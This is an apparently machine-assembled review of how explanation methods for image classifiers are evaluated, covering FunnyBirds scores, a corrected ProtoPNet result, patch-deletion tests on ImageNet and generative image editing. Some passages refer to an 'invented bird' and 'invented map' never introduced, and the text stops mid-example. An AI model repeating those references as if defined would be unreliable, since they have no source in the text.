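In 2023, Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method, so their results describe the networks and methods of that time. Other researchers have since found an error that made one of the 24 combinations look far worse than it was.

### The methods and their scores

The tests used six explanation methods on each of three standard networks, VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a reference image, usually black, to the actual image, then multiplies this average by the pixel's change between the two images. A third method takes the absolute values of the Integrated Gradients scores. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by how strongly the class score responds to each, which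 gives a coarse heatmap. RISE hides random areas of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average class score when it was visible. The sixth method was LIME.

Two other methods, Rollout and Chefer LRP, work only on the vision transformer. Chefer LRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer.

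The remaining four combinations are networks with built-in explanations. BagNet scores patches of 33 × 33 pixels separately and combines the results. The layers of a B-cos network align their weights with the input, so the network's own computation can serve as a map. An $\mathcal{X}$-DNN has no constant terms in its layers, which makes Integrated Gradients quick to compute. The fourth is the prototype network ProtoPNet.

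| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| B-cos network | Built in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
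| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | LIME | 0.91 | – | – | 0.30 |

A dash marks a test that does not apply to the method.

BagNet came first. Hesse and colleagues suggest this is because it processes image regions more independently than other networks do, which suits an explanation that scores each region separately. Among the six methods that ran on all three standard networks, Integrated Gradients had the best average, 0.83.

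The choice of network affected the scores about as much as the choice of method. All six methods scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM was the best of the six on VGG16, but it scored 0.12 less than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, so someone who had tested only VGG16 would have recommended the wrong method for ResNet-50.

Taking absolute values in Integrated Gradients slightly raised completeness on all three networks but lowered contrastivity by 0.08 to 0.17. Hesse and colleagues say this contradicts earlier results from pixel-level tests. They argue that negative scores help to mark regions that don't belong to the class. For example, a red tail that counts against species A should have a negative score in the explanation for A, but taking the absolute value makes it look like evidence for A.

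### Why correctness was low

Correctness was the lowest score for 17 of the 19 combinations that had scores on all three dimensions, not counting ProtoPNet. The exceptions were RISE and Grad-CAM, both on the vision transformer.

The scale makes these scores look better than they are, because a random order of the parts scores 0.5 on average. The best score in the study, 0.79 for RISE on ViT-B/16, corresponds to a mean rank correlation of 0.58. The invented map that put the wings and tail ahead of the beak had a correlation of 0.6, although it ranked all five parts wrongly. The lowest score apart from ProtoPNet's, 0.51 for Input×Gradient on ViT-B/16, corresponds to a correlation of 0.02, or almost no agreement.

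Hesse and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods may find the important regions but fail to show how important each one is, or an attribution map may be too simple to describe what the network does. BagNet gives some support to the second explanation. Its class score combines separate patch scores, so its map accounts for that score almost perfectly, yet its correctness was only 0.76.

A map can account for an image's score and still rank the parts wrongly, because a part effect also depends on what appears once the part is removed. Suppose the patches around the beak contribute 3 points to the logit and those around the tail contribute 3.5. Without the beak, the beak patches show a bare face and contribute −1, so the part effect is 4. Without the tail, the tail patches show background and contribute 1, so the part effect is 2.5. The beak has the larger effect, but the map ranks the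 tail first because it reflects only the contributions in the original image, which don't show how the network will score the bare face.

Some of the shortfall may come from parts with almost no effect, whose order is arbitrary. Publishing how far apart the five effects usually are for each network would show how high a good explanation could score.

On VGG16 and ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM and RISE had the best correctness scores, and both produce coarse maps. RISE may have scored well because it measures what happens when regions disappear, which is close to what the test does. But a coarse map spreads its scores over large areas, so the sum for each part partly reflects the part's size. The study has no score for a uniform map, which would help separate these two explanations.

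### Zeros for tests that do not apply

The overall scores of LIME and Rollout are misleadingly low because they include zeros for tests that do not apply. LIME's overall score of 0.30 on VGG16 is the mean of 0.91 for completeness and two zeros, and a perfect completeness score would have raised it only to 0.33. LIME did well on completeness, the one dimension that applied to it. It matched Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, at 0.86, and scored slightly higher on ViT-B/16, at 0.90 against 0.88. Hesse and colleagues describe the two methods' completeness as similar.

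Rollout's overall score of 0.52 is the mean of three scores: 0.81, 0.76 and, for contrastivity, 0. Its correctness score was the second-highest on the vision transformer, behind RISE and just ahead of Chefer LRP. The zero for contrastivity is fair, but someone who only wants to know which parts of the image a transformer used would be wrong to reject Rollout because of its overall score.

### How large a difference has to be

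A difference between two methods' scores is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation expected by chance. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the evaluation for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the overall scores changed by at most 0.039 between training runs and 0.009 with the larger test set, so the training run affects the scores more than the choice of test images does.

The convolutional networks were more stable than the transformer. Their overall scores changed by 0.023 or less between runs, while the transformer's changed by 0.035 and 0.039. Hesse and colleagues noticed that scores tended to change more when accuracy changed more, and they suggest accuracy as a rough indicator of stability. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only three pairs of networks.

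BagNet's lead of 0.04 over the next-best combinations is slightly larger than any of these changes, so it is probably real. Some of the other reported differences are too small to rely on:

- The B-cos network beat Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 by 0.82 to 0.81. Its advantage in correctness, 0.69 against 0.59, is more convincing.
- Removing the constant terms from ResNet-50 to make an $\mathcal{X}$-DNN raised correctness from 0.59 to 0.60. Simply training ResNet-50 again changed this score by 0.022.
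- RISE scored better than Input×Gradient on VGG16 and worse on ResNet-50, which Hesse and colleagues cite as evidence that the order of methods depends on the network. On ResNet-50 the gap is only 0.02. Grad-CAM's fall from first place is better evidence for the same conclusion.

Taking absolute values reduced contrastivity by at least 0.08 on every network. This loss is too large to be explained by variation between runs, which was at most 0.037 for Integrated Gradients.

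These checks only detect random variation. A mistake in the evaluation code affects every training run and every test set, so the scores can be stable but wrong.

### The ProtoPNet correction

ProtoPNet originally scored 0.24 for correctness and 0.48 overall. Only LIME, with its two zeros, had a lower overall score. Hesse and colleagues concluded that ProtoPNet had poor correctness and contrastivity. They attributed this to its poor localisation and, citing earlier findings, to the similarities it detects making little sense to people.

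Opłatek and colleagues suspected that the bounding boxes were to blame, so they rebuilt the experiment and tested the similarity maps behind the boxes instead. When Hesse and colleagues later released the original code and trained network, Opłatek and colleagues found what they call a critical error in the release. They reported it on the project's GitHub page and added corrected results to their paper as an erratum.

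| Test | As published in 2023 | Error fixed, bounding boxes | Error fixed, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Single deletion (correctness) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity (contrastivity) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

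The erratum gives the scores for the individual tests. The two corrected overall scores follow from the formula for the mean. With bounding boxes, completeness is 0.75, so the overall score is

$$\frac{0.75 + 0.75 + 0.56}{3} \approx 0.69.$$

Opłatek and colleagues do not say in the erratum what the error was, but it was probably in calculating or comparing the numbers that two of the tests use for each part. The results of those two tests changed a lot, while the results of the four tests that need only a list of important parts hardly changed. The correctness score also went from a mean correlation of −0.52 to one of 0.50, as one would expect if the code had reversed the order of the parts.

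The original score of 0.24 was suspicious even without access to the code. Random orders of the parts would rarely score below 0.48 over 500 images. To score 0.24, the explanation must have consistently ranked the important parts last, which requires some information about which parts are important. Poor localisation would make the ranking more random and pull the score towards 0.5, so it couldn't easily explain a score this low. A routine check for correctness scores well below 0.5 would have caught this case.

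The conclusion that ProtoPNet has poor correctness therefore no longer holds. Its corrected score of 0.75 equals that of Grad-CAM on VGG16 and is higher than that of any method on the standard ResNet-50. Its score with similarity maps, 0.83, is higher than any correctness score in the 2023 study. Its overall score of 0.69 is level with that of Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 instead of far below it.

The conclusion about contrastivity still largely holds. A score of 0.56 is only slightly better than guessing, and 0.64 is still low compared with the 0.98 of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50. Large bounding boxes may partly account for these low scores, because they add importance to every part inside them, whichever species the explanation is for. Distractibility also remains low, so ProtoPNet's explanations still mark many things that don't matter to the network.

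The correction also changes the argument of Opłatek and colleagues, because the choice between boxes and similarity maps matters much less than it first seemed. In the original text, they credited the maps with nearly all of the improvement in correctness. According to the erratum, fixing the code raised the score by 0.51 and the maps added another 0.08. Opłatek and colleagues maintain that their conclusions still hold, and the direction of every change supports them. Compared with boxes, the maps raise the scores for correctness, contrastivity and distractibility and lower those on the three completeness tests, because boxes mark too many parts as important.

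The tables in the original paper and its supplement give the old value of 0.24. Anyone comparing a new prototype network with ProtoPNet should use the corrected scores, because a network that scores 0.60 would look much better than ProtoPNet against the old value but would be worse against the corrected one.

### Prototypes and swaps that join different parts

Hesse and colleagues also designed two tests for particular types of explanation. The tests measure coherence (whether an explanation makes sense to a person) without asking people.

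The first test checks whether the patches that ProtoPNet matches look alike. If the patch in the test image shows a beak, the matching prototype should too. Hesse and colleagues assume that people don't find a beak similar to a wing. They admit that this is debatable for real images but consider it reasonable for their cartoon birds.

Of 1,000 patches, 510 touched at least one part that also appeared in the prototype. In 26.3% of cases, the patch in the test image touched none of the five parts and showed only background or the neutral body, which is the same for every species. Another 18.5% of the patches contained four or five parts. These large patches count as matches too easily, because a patch that contains nearly the whole bird will share a part with almost any prototype. Probably fewer than 510 matches would therefore help a person.

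The erratum does not mention this test. The test depends on where the patches lie and which parts they touch, not on the importance of each part, so an error confined to part importances would not change the counts. Rerunning the test with the corrected code would show whether they change.

If the counts are right, ProtoPNet's explanations are fairly faithful but often unhelpful. The network may respond to a similarity between a foot and a beak. An explanation that shows this match describes the network correctly and can score well on correctness, but a person learns little from it. Hesse and colleagues treated the odd matches as a reason for the low correctness score. The corrected score shows that an explanation can do well on correctness and badly on coherence.

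The second test examined counterfactual visual explanations, which show what would have to change for the network to choose another class. The method takes images of two species and divides the network's internal feature maps for both into cells. It then replaces cells of the first image with cells of the second, choosing the swaps that move the prediction most strongly towards the second species. The swapped regions are the explanation. A swap makes sense to a person if it exchanges a beak for a beak, but not an eye for a piece of neck.

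Hesse and colleagues ran the method on VGG16 and counted the swaps that did not touch the same part in both images.

| Difference between the birds | Same viewpoint | Different viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| Several parts (4.07 on average) | 2.75 | 2.62 |

For two birds that differ only in their tails and stand in the same position, swapping the tails should be enough, but the method still made an average of 1.65 mismatched swaps. This is the test's most telling result, because neither a difference in viewpoint nor the number of differing parts can explain it.

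Hesse and colleagues expected different viewpoints to make the task harder, but the number of mismatches was slightly lower. It rose when more parts differed, though they didn't divide it by the total number of swaps. Birds that differ in four parts probably need more swaps than birds that differ in one, so the number of mismatches may rise even if the rate per swap doesn't. The error in the ProtoPNet code doesn't obviously affect these results, since this test doesn't use ProtoPNet.

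### What later methods achieved

Researchers have since used the FunnyBirds tests to evaluate new explanation methods, and their results show little progress on correctness.

*OMENN* is meant to describe exactly how each pixel contributes to the logit. It rewrites every layer of a trained network as multiplication by a matrix whose entries depend on the image. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix for the whole network, and the resulting pixel contributions add up exactly to the logit.

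On the vision transformer, OMENN scores 0.87 overall and 0.74 for correctness, while Chefer LRP scores 0.86 and 0.74. On ResNet-50, OMENN's correctness is 0.53, barely better than a random order, and its overall score of 0.74 is well below the 0.81 of Integrated Gradients. Yet according to a figure caption in the paper, OMENN surpasses all other methods on both convolutional networks. On VGG16, the paper gives OMENN an overall score of 0.89, but the three dimension scores in the same row, 0.93, 0.71 and 0.97, have a mean of 0.87. With 0.87, OMENN still has the highest overall score on VGG16, but its lead is 0.01 instead of 0.03.

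An exact breakdown of the logit does not guarantee a correct ranking, for the same reason as with BagNet. OMENN's matrix is specific to one image, and when a part is removed, the network effectively uses a different matrix. The maps in OMENN's experiments are not exact, because the method discards all negative contributions, removes outliers and smooths the result.

Myana and colleagues developed Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients to make attribution maps less noisy. Like Integrated Gradients, it follows a path from a black image to the actual image, here in 200 steps. At step *k* the network's output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$, and the method divides this change among the pixels:

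$$\phi_i = \sum_k \frac{e^{g_{i,k}^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_{j,k}^2/\tau}}\;\delta f^{(k)},$$

where $g_{i,k}$ is the gradient of pixel value *i* at that step. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly large gradients dominate. A very high temperature gives every pixel the same share, while a very low one gives nearly everything to a few pixels. Myana and colleagues found that a value of 3 worked well for several networks.

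On photographs, the maps matched the outlines of objects about 24% better than those of the next-best method and were about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image. On FunnyBirds, the method led by 3.4% on completeness and 2.1% on contrastivity, averaged over three networks, but only came within 1.5% of the strongest competitor on correctness. Reducing noise evidently helps locate the important regions but not rank them.

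The method's weights stay nearly equal unless some gradients are unusually large. When the weights are nearly equal, the sum for each part depends heavily on the part's area, so a comparison with a uniform map would be especially useful here.

*ConEx* reports the clearest gain in correctness on the standard ResNet-50. It explains a prediction through named concepts such as "yellow beak". For each concept, it finds a characteristic pattern in the network's internal activity, uses the pattern to locate the concept in the image and combines the result with layer-wise relevance propagation. It then blacks out the region where it found the concept and weights the concept by the relative fall in the class probability,

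$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x_{\setminus k})}{p(x)}.$$

ConEx scored 0.78 on completeness, 0.64 on correctness and 0.92 on contrastivity, the highest of the six methods compared on each dimension. The researchers chose the other five by their results on insertion and deletion tests, which alter pixels and are prone to domain shift, the problem this comparison was designed to avoid. Integrated Gradients, which did poorly on insertion, was not included.

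In the 2023 study, Integrated Gradients scored 0.86, 0.59 and 0.98 on the same ResNet-50. Its overall score of 0.81 is higher than ConEx's 0.78, so ConEx is ahead only on correctness. Comparisons between papers are somewhat uncertain, because the ConEx paper reports a contrastivity of 0.68 for Grad-CAM, while Hesse and colleagues reported 0.78. The two papers' correctness scores agree to within 0.02 for both Grad-CAM and RISE, so differences in implementation probably don't fully explain ConEx's 0.05 lead on correctness.

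ConEx also had an advantage over its competitors, because its developers supplied the five bird parts as its concepts. It measured the effect of hiding those parts, yet its correctness corresponds to a mean correlation of only 0.28. This may be because it blacks out pixels, which brings back the domain shift that re-rendering avoids, and because it tracks probabilities, which hardly change while the network remains confident.

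The table compares the correctness of methods for the standard ResNet-50 with that of specialised networks that use a ResNet-50 backbone, sometimes slightly modified.

| Network and explanation | Correctness | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OMENN (2024) | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM (2023) | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients (2023) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| $\mathcal{X}$-DNN (2023) | 0.60 | 0.20 |

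| ResNet-50, ConEx (2026) | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| B-cos network (2023) | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| ProtoPNet, bounding boxes (corrected 2024) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet, similarity maps (2024) | 0.83 | 0.66 |

In three years, the best correctness score for the standard network in these papers rose from 0.59 to 0.64. Changing the network made a larger difference, and after the correction ProtoPNet, which had seemed to be the worst, has the highest score. This doesn't prove that ProtoPNet's explanations are better, because each network has its own part effects and some sets of effects may be easier to rank than others. Applying Integrated Gradients to the released ProtoPNet would help to show why its score is higher. If Integrated Gradients also scored around 0.8, that would mean the network is easier to explain, whereas a score still near 0.6 would mean that ProtoPNet's own explanations account for the difference.

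## Removing content from photographs

Researchers who work with photographs have no 3D scene to edit, so they have tried two substitutes for part removal. Some blank out fixed squares, after training the classifier to handle them. Others use a generative model, a network that produces images, to redraw the photograph without the unwanted content. Blanking changes a known set of pixels, but the square rarely lines up with a part. A generative model can target a specific part, such as a beak, but it may also change other things in the image.

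### Deleting one patch at a time

In 2024, Hesse and colleagues developed the blanking test for ImageNet photographs and named it the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS). They divide each photograph into a grid of 16 equal patches, each 56 × 56 pixels at the common input size of 224 × 224.

Before the test, they fine-tune a trained ImageNet classifier, overwriting one randomly chosen patch with zeros in half of the training images. Images are usually prepared by subtracting the dataset's average colour, so a patch of zeros is equivalent to a flat square of that colour. The fine-tuning takes 30 passes through the training images and about seven hours for a ResNet-50 on their hardware.

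They then run the fine-tuned network on the intact test image and on 16 copies, each without a different patch. The importance of a patch is the fall in the target logit when that patch is missing. To score an attribution map, they add up the pixel scores in each patch and compute the Spearman correlation ρ between the 16 sums, $A_n$, and the 16 falls, $\Delta_n$. The IDSDS is the average over all *N* images:

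$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho(A_n, \Delta_n).$$

Unlike the single-deletion score in FunnyBirds, this average isn't rescaled, so a random order scores 0 and an IDSDS of 0.25 corresponds to 0.625 in FunnyBirds.

Half of the training images stay intact because each of the 16 comparisons needs one intact and one damaged image. Intact and damaged images therefore carry equal weight in training and in the test, and every patch is missing equally often. Hesse and colleagues call the match between training and test exact, assuming that ImageNet's test photographs resemble its training photographs, which they admit is debatable. As in FunnyBirds, the same network can be used for all attribution methods.

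### Why a random patch gives nothing away

Masks that depend on the image, like those in ROAR, can leak the class. In terms of the entropy *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits, the information that a mask *M* carries about the class *C* is

$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C).$$

Each of the 16 positions is equally likely, whatever the photograph shows. The uncertainty about the position is therefore $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits whether or not the class is known, which means the mutual information between position and class is 0. In the analysis of Rong and colleagues, a mask leaks class information only if this mutual information exceeds an offsetting term. That term is never negative, so this mask doesn't leak.

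The proof fails for masks cut along object parts. Suppose two equally common species stand in the same pose, one with a hooked beak and the other with a straight one. A mask that follows the beak's outline then has two equally likely shapes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the species removes that uncertainty, so the mask's shape alone provides 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about the species, enough to tell the two apart.

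Outlines in real photographs also vary with pose and distance, so they would usually reveal less, but masking a part would still not guarantee that its information is removed. Hesse and colleagues reject masks based on image content for this reason. A rectangle around the beak would hide its outline, but a heron's rectangle would still be longer than a finch's. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the masks alone would give a lower limit on how much they reveal.

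### What the fine-tuning changes

Hesse and colleagues checked the accuracy of each network before and after fine-tuning, on intact photographs and on photographs without their most damaging patch.

| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst patch missing, before | Worst patch missing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 41.94% | 53.97% |
| VGG16 | 71.59% | 72.07% | 36.39% | 46.31% |
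| ViT-B/16 | 81.43% | 82.74% | 57.92% | 64.55% |
| BagNet-33 | 64.21% | 68.37% | 47.36% | 55.21% |

ResNet-50 gained 12 points on the damaged photographs and less than 1 point on the intact ones, so most of the gain came from learning to handle missing patches. The flat squares may no longer disrupt the network's predictions, as intended, or the network may have learned to rely on more of the image than before.

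The labels could make this second change more likely. If the missing patch completely covers a small goldfinch, ordinary data augmentation would still keep the label "goldfinch", and the network would have to guess from the branch and the sky. FunnyBirds avoids this by counting every species that fits the remaining parts as correct, but nobody has a list of which classes fit what remains of an ImageNet photograph.

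Hesse and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned network still resembles the original by comparing the probabilities that the two gave to the target class. These probabilities differed by an average of 0.049 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG16, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG16. Grad-CAM maps also differed less between the fine-tuned and original versions (0.047 for ResNet-50 and 0.039 for VGG16) than between the two original networks (0.193). Randomly selected channels in the last convolutional layer responded to much the same images before and after fine-tuning.

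These results suggest that fine-tuning preserves most of the network's behaviour, but another architecture is a lenient baseline. The difference between two ResNet-50 networks trained from different random starts would be a stricter one. It would also help to compare the 16 patch effects of an image before and after fine-tuning, since the test measures these effects.

The ranking of the methods changed little when Hesse and colleagues varied the setup. Across five fine-tuning runs, the rankings had correlations of at least 0.996. Replacing the zeros with random colours gave a correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking, and a heavy blur gave 0.96. Using 4 patches instead of 16 gave 0.93, and using 64 gave 0.90. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, which makes them hard to tell apart.

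### Scores on ImageNet

The 2024 study evaluated 23 attribution methods. The table shows some of the scores for ResNet-50 and the scores from the same test on the original network, which had not been trained on images with missing patches.

| Method | Original network | Fine-tuned network (IDSDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-colour reference | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
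| Integrated Gradients, reference of zeros | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, random-colour reference, absolute values | 0.209 | 0.125 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM leads clearly on the original network but falls behind Integrated Gradients after fine-tuning. Domain shift changed which method ranked first, but the rankings before and after fine-tuning are still similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

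Even the best of these methods ranked the patches poorly, scoring about 0.25. As in FunnyBirds, this may be partly because some effects are too small to rank. A typical photograph has several patches of sky or grass that hardly affect the logit.

Two networks with built-in explanations did better. A B-cos network reached 0.314 and BagNet-33 reached 0.797. Because BagNet scores small windows separately, a missing patch affects only the windows that overlap it, which is close to what single deletion assumes. But after fine-tuning, BagNet-33 classifies 68.37% of the photographs correctly, 8.55 percentage points less than ResNet-50.

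As in FunnyBirds, taking absolute values was harmful, halving the score of the best method. Earlier tests had favoured absolute values. Hesse and colleagues traced the conflict to incremental deletion, which keeps using a map of the intact photograph even when hardly any of the photograph is left. When they recomputed the map after every deletion, the signed maps of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did better than the absolute ones, so the earlier preference was at least partly a product of the test.

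Hesse and colleagues also found lower scores for deeper and wider ResNets, and higher scores for networks without batch normalisation (layers that rescale the activations) or constant terms. More accurate networks tended to have lower best scores, which they interpret as support for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The lower scores could also arise because more accurate networks recognise an object from many regions. Removing any one region would then have a small effect, and the true order of the patches would be harder for any method to predict.

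### A patch is not a part

A patch may contain half a beak, an eye and some sky. If removing the patch lowers the logit, it is unclear which of the three caused the drop. When a grid line splits the beak between two patches, removing either one leaves half the beak visible, so both patches may seem unimportant even to a classifier that depends heavily on beaks.

The beak falls in different patches in different photographs, so averaging a patch's effect over many birds doesn't measure the effect of the beak. IDSDS can compare explanation methods on photographs, but it can't show whether a classifier relies on beaks. That requires an intervention that targets the beak wherever it appears in each image.

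### Filling the gap with something plausible

Generative models offered a way to cover any region without leaving an unnatural hole. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed to treat the region as unseen and to average the classifier's output over everything that might plausibly be there:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\left[\, p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r) \,\right].$$

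Here $x_r$ is the content of region *r*, and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the photograph. A generative model produces the samples by filling in the region to match its surroundings, a process called infilling or inpainting. Zintgraf and colleagues had averaged over possible contents in 2017, one patch at a time. Chang and colleagues could fill several separate regions together, and searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserved the classifier's prediction.

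One study compared several ways to fill the removed regions: the average colour, blur, random noise and generative models. Its rough measure of artefacts was the share of each explanation map that lay outside a box around the object, across 1,971 ImageNet photographs. The strongest generative model gave the smallest share. This is only indirect evidence that it causes the fewest artefacts, since a classifier may really use the background.

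They also ran a deletion test on 1,533 photographs, using the generative model to fill the deleted pixels. With their maps, fewer pixels had to be deleted to lower the score by a given amount. The version whose maps came from the same generative model had an advantage in this test, but versions that used other generative fills also beat those that used blurred or random fills.

Infilling answers a different question from removal. If someone erases a beak and asks for a plausible fill, the most plausible fill is usually another beak. Take the invented bird with a target logit of 12.0 when complete and 8.0 without its beak. Suppose the generative model draws a hooked beak like the original in 70% of cases, which keeps the logit at 12.0, and a straight beak in the other 30%, which lowers it to 7.0. The average is

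$$0.7 \times 12.0 + 0.3 \times 7.0 = 10.5,$$

so the infilling effect is 1.5, while the part effect is 4.0. Infilling measures what this beak adds to what the rest of the bird already suggests. Removal measures what it adds compared with having no beak.

*Visual Jenga* (2025) uses this dependence on context to study how the objects in a scene support each other. The method masks an object, fills the gap several times and measures how much the fills differ. If they vary widely, the rest of the scene doesn't require that object, so it is a good candidate to remove first. The method uses a separate tool, Adobe Firefly, to remove it. A researcher could use the same measure as a warning, because when all the fills look alike, the model is probably putting the part back.

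Infilling can also replace content deliberately. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to redraw the patches that an attribution map ranks highest, with the classifier's second choice as the target class. The test redraws at most 50% of the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often produces the second class by adding another object. It also leaves out classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw reliably, a particular problem with fine-grained classes such as similar bird species.

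### Changing one attribute or removing one object

Newer editing models take a whole photograph and a written instruction. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used one of these models, Flux2, to build two sets of image pairs for *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Researchers hope each feature stands for something people can name, such as a striped belly.

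The synCUB pairs come from the bird photographs in CUB-200-2011. The two images in each pair differ in one attribute of the bird, such as whether its breast is solid or spotted. Flux2 receives the original photograph, a second photograph that shows the desired attribute, and instructions to change only that attribute. The synCOCO pairs come from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 types of object. Flux2 removes every instance of one type, such as umbrellas. Klotz and colleagues do not add objects to these scenes because many additions would look absurd.

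To check the edits, they trained a ResNet-50 on the original labels of each collection. They flagged a pair for inspection if the model misclassified the edited attribute or object in either image. People then reviewed flagged synCUB pairs and every synCOCO pair in the final set.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or object types covered | 43 | 79 |
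| Rejected in a blind check, flagged pairs | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| Rejected in a blind check, unflagged pairs | 10.7% | 32.7% |
| F1 of the checking classifier, original images | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| F1 of the checking classifier, edited images | 0.42 | 0.42 |

F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

Object removal often failed. Human reviewers accepted 2,534 of the 3,992 synCOCO pairs they saw (63%). Most of the rejected pairs that had passed the automatic check still showed part of the object. Another 5,000 or so pairs had been flagged and were never reviewed, so the 72% of pairs left out of the final set may include successful edits.

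The automatic check was a weak filter. In the blind comparison of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs, people rejected more of the flagged ones in both datasets, but the difference for synCOCO could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). For synCUB, nobody reviewed the unflagged pairs before they entered the dataset, and Klotz and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of them are faulty. The flagged pairs that reviewers kept may be no cleaner, since reviewers removed only 130 of about 1,650 (8%), while people in the blind comparison rejected 20.7%.

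Klotz and colleagues attribute the fall in F1 to the shift that the edits introduce. Failed edits and unusual combinations of attributes probably contribute as well. Because a classifier trained on ordinary photographs became less reliable on the edited ones, anyone measuring part effects this way can't assume that a change in its output comes from the intended edit.

A feature for spotted breasts should switch on when the spots appear, and Klotz and colleagues use the image pairs to score how consistently this happens. In some types of autoencoder, larger collections of features matched the human labels better but responded less reliably to the edits, a weakness that the labels alone did not reveal. One feature that seemed to stand for "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, including one without a visible ball.

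Neither dataset removes a part of an object. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a study of how people and vision-language models name unfamiliar things, does. The language model GPT-4o mini lists the removable parts of an object such as a golden retriever, with the most noticeable changes last, and each level of editing targets the next part on the list. This order suits a study of how much an object can change before its name no longer fits, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison between parts, because the important ones always come at a later level.

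Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure how much the predicted class's logit falls when a visual cue, which can be an object part, is removed. Their main tests avoid generative editing by using Waterbirds and UrbanCars, whose images are cut-out photographs pasted onto backgrounds. They can therefore swap the background or a secondary object while keeping the foreground fixed, which gives them some of the control of a rendered scene. This method requires layers that someone has already separated, and the datasets don't separate object parts such as a bird's beak.

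### How edited images mislead

An editing model can distort the measured effect in several ways, and each calls for a different check.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the measurement | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The part is still there, or a similar one takes its place | The effect is too small | Inspect the region; repeat the edit with other random seeds |
| Something else changes too | The effect can be too large or too small | Paste only the edited region into the original photograph |
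| The editor leaves traces in texture or sharpness | The classifier may react to the traces | Run an edit that should change nothing |
| A new object appears | The logit reflects the addition as well | Ask a reviewer to list new objects |

*PROVE* (2026), a benchmark for object removal, shows how to organise the inspection. A language model compares the images before and after the edit and rates the removal, the naturalness of the result and its physical detail from 1 to 5. The ratings for naturalness and physical detail can't exceed the rating for removal, so an attractive picture that still contains the object can't score well. The model also names any new object the edit introduced, such as a ghostly figure. Measures of pixel similarity are a poor replacement for this inspection. For one removal method, two common measures, PSNR and SSIM, improved as the method took fewer steps, even though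 the results looked clearly worse.

An edit may look realistic and still change attributes it was meant to leave alone. Klotz and colleagues counted how often features for those attributes switched on or off, and found rates of 12% in synCOCO and 21% in synCUB, which they consider low. Repeating the count on image pairs with no requested change would show how much of this switching comes from the editing process itself.

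Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use such an empty edit as a standard test of image generators. They call this test composition, and it checks that the output matches the input when nothing is supposed to change. They also test effectiveness, whether a separate predictor detects the intended change, and reversibility, whether undoing the change restores the original. Reversibility is hard to apply to part removal because an editor given only a beakless bird can't determine which beak to put back. It should at least leave the wings and tail unchanged.

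For a part effect, the empty edit should go through the classifier too, since small differences between pixels may or may not matter to it. Suppose the invented bird gives these logits:

| Image | Target logit |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 12.0 |
| Empty edit | 11.4 |
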